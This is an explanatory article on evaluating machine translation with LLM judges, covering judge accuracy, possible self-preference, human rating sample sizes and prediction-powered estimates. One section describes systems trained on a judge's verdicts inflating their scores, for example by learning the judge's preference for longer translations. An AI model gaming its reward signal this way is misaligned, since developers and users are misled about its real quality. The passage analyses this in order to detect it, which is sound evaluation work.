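### How LLM judges differ from COMET

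COMET and related metrics take in two or three texts and return the kind of score they learned from their training ratings. An LLM judge works from written instructions, which can name the target language, list the types of error to look for, or supply the surrounding document. This has become more important because, in the 2026 contest, a translation could lose marks for ignoring a glossary or a request for a formal tone, and COMET-22 has no input for such a request.

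Unlike nearly all COMET and MetricX models, an LLM judge usually isn't fine-tuned on WMT ratings. That should make it more independent of a COMET-Kiwi reward than MetricX is. It can still share errors with those models, since they all learned from large amounts of web text.

LLM judges vary widely in accuracy, and in the 2026 results reprinted in *Hy-MT3*, the choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. A judge built on Gemini 3.6 Flash had an overall agreement with raters of 0.830, while one built on the older Llama 3.3 70B had 0.697, below the 0.746 of chrF. Tencent's TransRubric, which has the judge check each translation against a detailed list of possible errors, reached 0.832 with the same Gemini model. Large commercial models are not essential, though. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human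 rankings of systems better than the traditional neural metrics did.

Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten people's scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. Tencent concludes that the judge is far more consistent than people, but the comparison is between ten different people and one pair of models run ten times. A model that overrates the same fault every time will be consistent, and repeated runs will not reveal its error.

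The accuracy test is more informative. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of them beat TransRubric. The correct answers were based on the annotators' own scores after experts had revised them, which should have favoured the annotators.

### Whether judges favour related models

A judge may overrate translations by its own model or by others from the same company, perhaps because it finds their wording natural. The *Hy-MT3* results allow a partial check. They score the same systems with TransRubric, this time using one DeepSeek and one Qwen model as judges, and with GEMBA, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS. These are the averages over four sets of texts for five leading models:

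| Translation model | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | OpenAI judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.45 | 82.56 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads by two points when it is one of the two judges and comes fourth when the judge is OpenAI's, which is consistent with favouritism. But Qwen3.8-Max is last of the five under both methods, so having a Qwen judge gave it no obvious advantage. On the 2026 contest texts alone, the OpenAI judge also ranked Qwen3.8-Max first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second, well ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol. The two methods use different instructions as well as different models, so the reversal in the averages has more than one possible cause.

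The 2025 scores show little sign of self-preference either. For Czech, the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini's translations higher than GPT-4.1's, while the Command A judge ranked GPT-4.1's first. Command A ranked its own translations tenth, and GPT-4.1 ranked them eleventh.

In the Czech results, two judges from different companies overrated the same system. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where accurate models tended to share wrong answers regardless of who built them. A developer who picks a judge from another company avoids the most obvious connection, but two strong models may still give high scores to the same qualities.

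### When the judge supplies the reward

An LLM judge used to supply the reward or select the output becomes as unreliable a check as any other optimised metric. When Pombal and colleagues used two judges for reranking, those judges' scores rose while COMET and chrF fell. Some teams in the 2025 contest had trained on the judging method that the panel used.

The inflation can come from a judge's preferences that have nothing to do with translation. In their entry for the 2026 contest, Wu and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and length of the two candidates, but a judge may not comply. If a judge still slightly prefers longer translations, a system that trains on its verdicts can learn to write longer ones, and a second judge with the same preference will reward them again. Running each comparison in both orders removes most of the effect of order, but the effect of length is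 harder to remove.

A company can tune its system to a judge indirectly, without training on it. Tencent developed TransRubric both to measure progress and to guide the development of Hy-MT3, then used it as the main metric for comparing Hy-MT3 with competitors. A quick test for inflation, based on the idea behind MINTADJUST, is to compare Hy-MT3's TransRubric score with those of systems that another judge rates about equally. If TransRubric had inflated Hy-MT3's score, it should have been higher than theirs. On the 2026 contest texts, the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 81.1 with the OpenAI judge, and five systems from other developers scored between 81.2 and 81.8. Hy-MT3's TransRubric score was 85.6, below the five systems' average of 86.6.

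The five TransRubric scores ranged from 81.7 to 89.5, so this test could only have detected a large distortion. Both methods also compared the translations with the same references, and the test would not reveal errors that the two kinds of judge share.

### How many human ratings a comparison needs

Each of these safeguards relies on some metric or judge being independent of the training reward, and only human ratings can test whether it is. Developers therefore have to decide how many ratings to buy.

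In 2025, the organisers collected between 326 and 450 ratings per system for each language pair. The 430 for English–Italian took about 12 hours per system. Even so, the top four systems, whose averages ran from 78.7 to 79.4, remained tied.

Agreement between raters ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Raters who worked faster or marked more errors did not agree any better or worse. Agreement for Arabic was high partly because the systems' average scores ranged from about 1 to 77 out of 100, so almost anyone would rank their translations in the same order. For Chinese, where most systems scored between 75 and 88, agreement was only 0.23. Two versions of one system are likely to differ even less than the Chinese systems did, so ratings comparing them are likely to be noisy.

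The number of segments needed depends on how much the rated difference between the versions varies from segment to segment. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is about

*segments* = (2.8 × *standard deviation of the differences* / *true difference*)²

Suppose that the standard deviation is 20 points on the 100-point scale. This is an invented figure but a plausible one, given that two people rating the same translation typically differ by 17 to 20 points. Zouhar and colleagues measured 55.4 seconds per translated segment when raters saw two translations at once. Rating both versions would then take:

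| True difference | Segments | Rating time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 125 | 4 hours |
| 2 points | 784 | 24 hours |
| 1 point | 3,136 | 97 hours |

Four hours is practical for an important release, but detecting the small gains that often separate one training run from the next takes far longer.

Side-by-side rating suits this comparison because the same person scores both versions, so that person's strictness cancels out. The layout has to stay the same throughout because it can change the scores. In the tests by Zouhar and colleagues, one system averaged 58.0 when raters saw single translations and 68.7 when they saw pairs. They also found that the quality of the other translations on the screen had a very small but consistent effect on scores. Raters should not know which version is which, and the order should be random.

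### Combining a few ratings with many scores

The method that Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested, which combines a few human ratings with many metric scores, is called prediction-powered evaluation. The developer picks segments at random for people to rate and scores those and many others with the metric. The estimated improvement is then

*estimate* = *H* + *w* × (*M*ᵤ − *M*ᵣ)

*H* is the average difference between the two versions according to the raters. *M*ᵣ is the average difference according to the metric on the same rated segments, and *M*ᵤ is the metric's average difference on the unrated segments. The weight *w* is larger for metrics that follow the ratings closely and near zero for a metric unrelated to them.

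Suppose people rate 500 segments and find the new version 1.5 points better. The metric scores it 5.5 points higher on those segments and 5.0 points higher on 5,000 others, so the new version apparently did slightly better on the rated segments than on the test set as a whole. With a weight of 0.55, the estimate is 1.5 + 0.55 × (5.0 − 5.5), or about 1.2 points.

The metric showed a gain of five points, but almost none of it appeared in the estimate, because the metric affects the estimate only through the gap between its two averages. If training has inflated the metric by four points on every segment, both averages rise by four and the estimate stays the same. A developer can therefore use a related metric here, or even the reward itself, without its average inflation affecting the result.

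An inflated metric is less useful because the inflation usually varies from segment to segment. The metric then follows the human ratings less closely, so it saves fewer ratings. In this example, if the metric's differences and the raters' differences have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls from 0.89 to 0.73 points, but at 0.3 it falls only to 0.86. The plausible range includes zero in both cases, so 500 ratings would not have shown that the new version was better.

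The formula also requires randomly chosen segments. Developers often ask raters to look at the segments where two metrics disagree most or where the reward rose most. Those segments best show what a system has learned to exploit, but they are not typical of the test set, so using their ratings in the formula would bias the estimate. A developer who wants to find exploits and also use the formula needs two separate sets of ratings.
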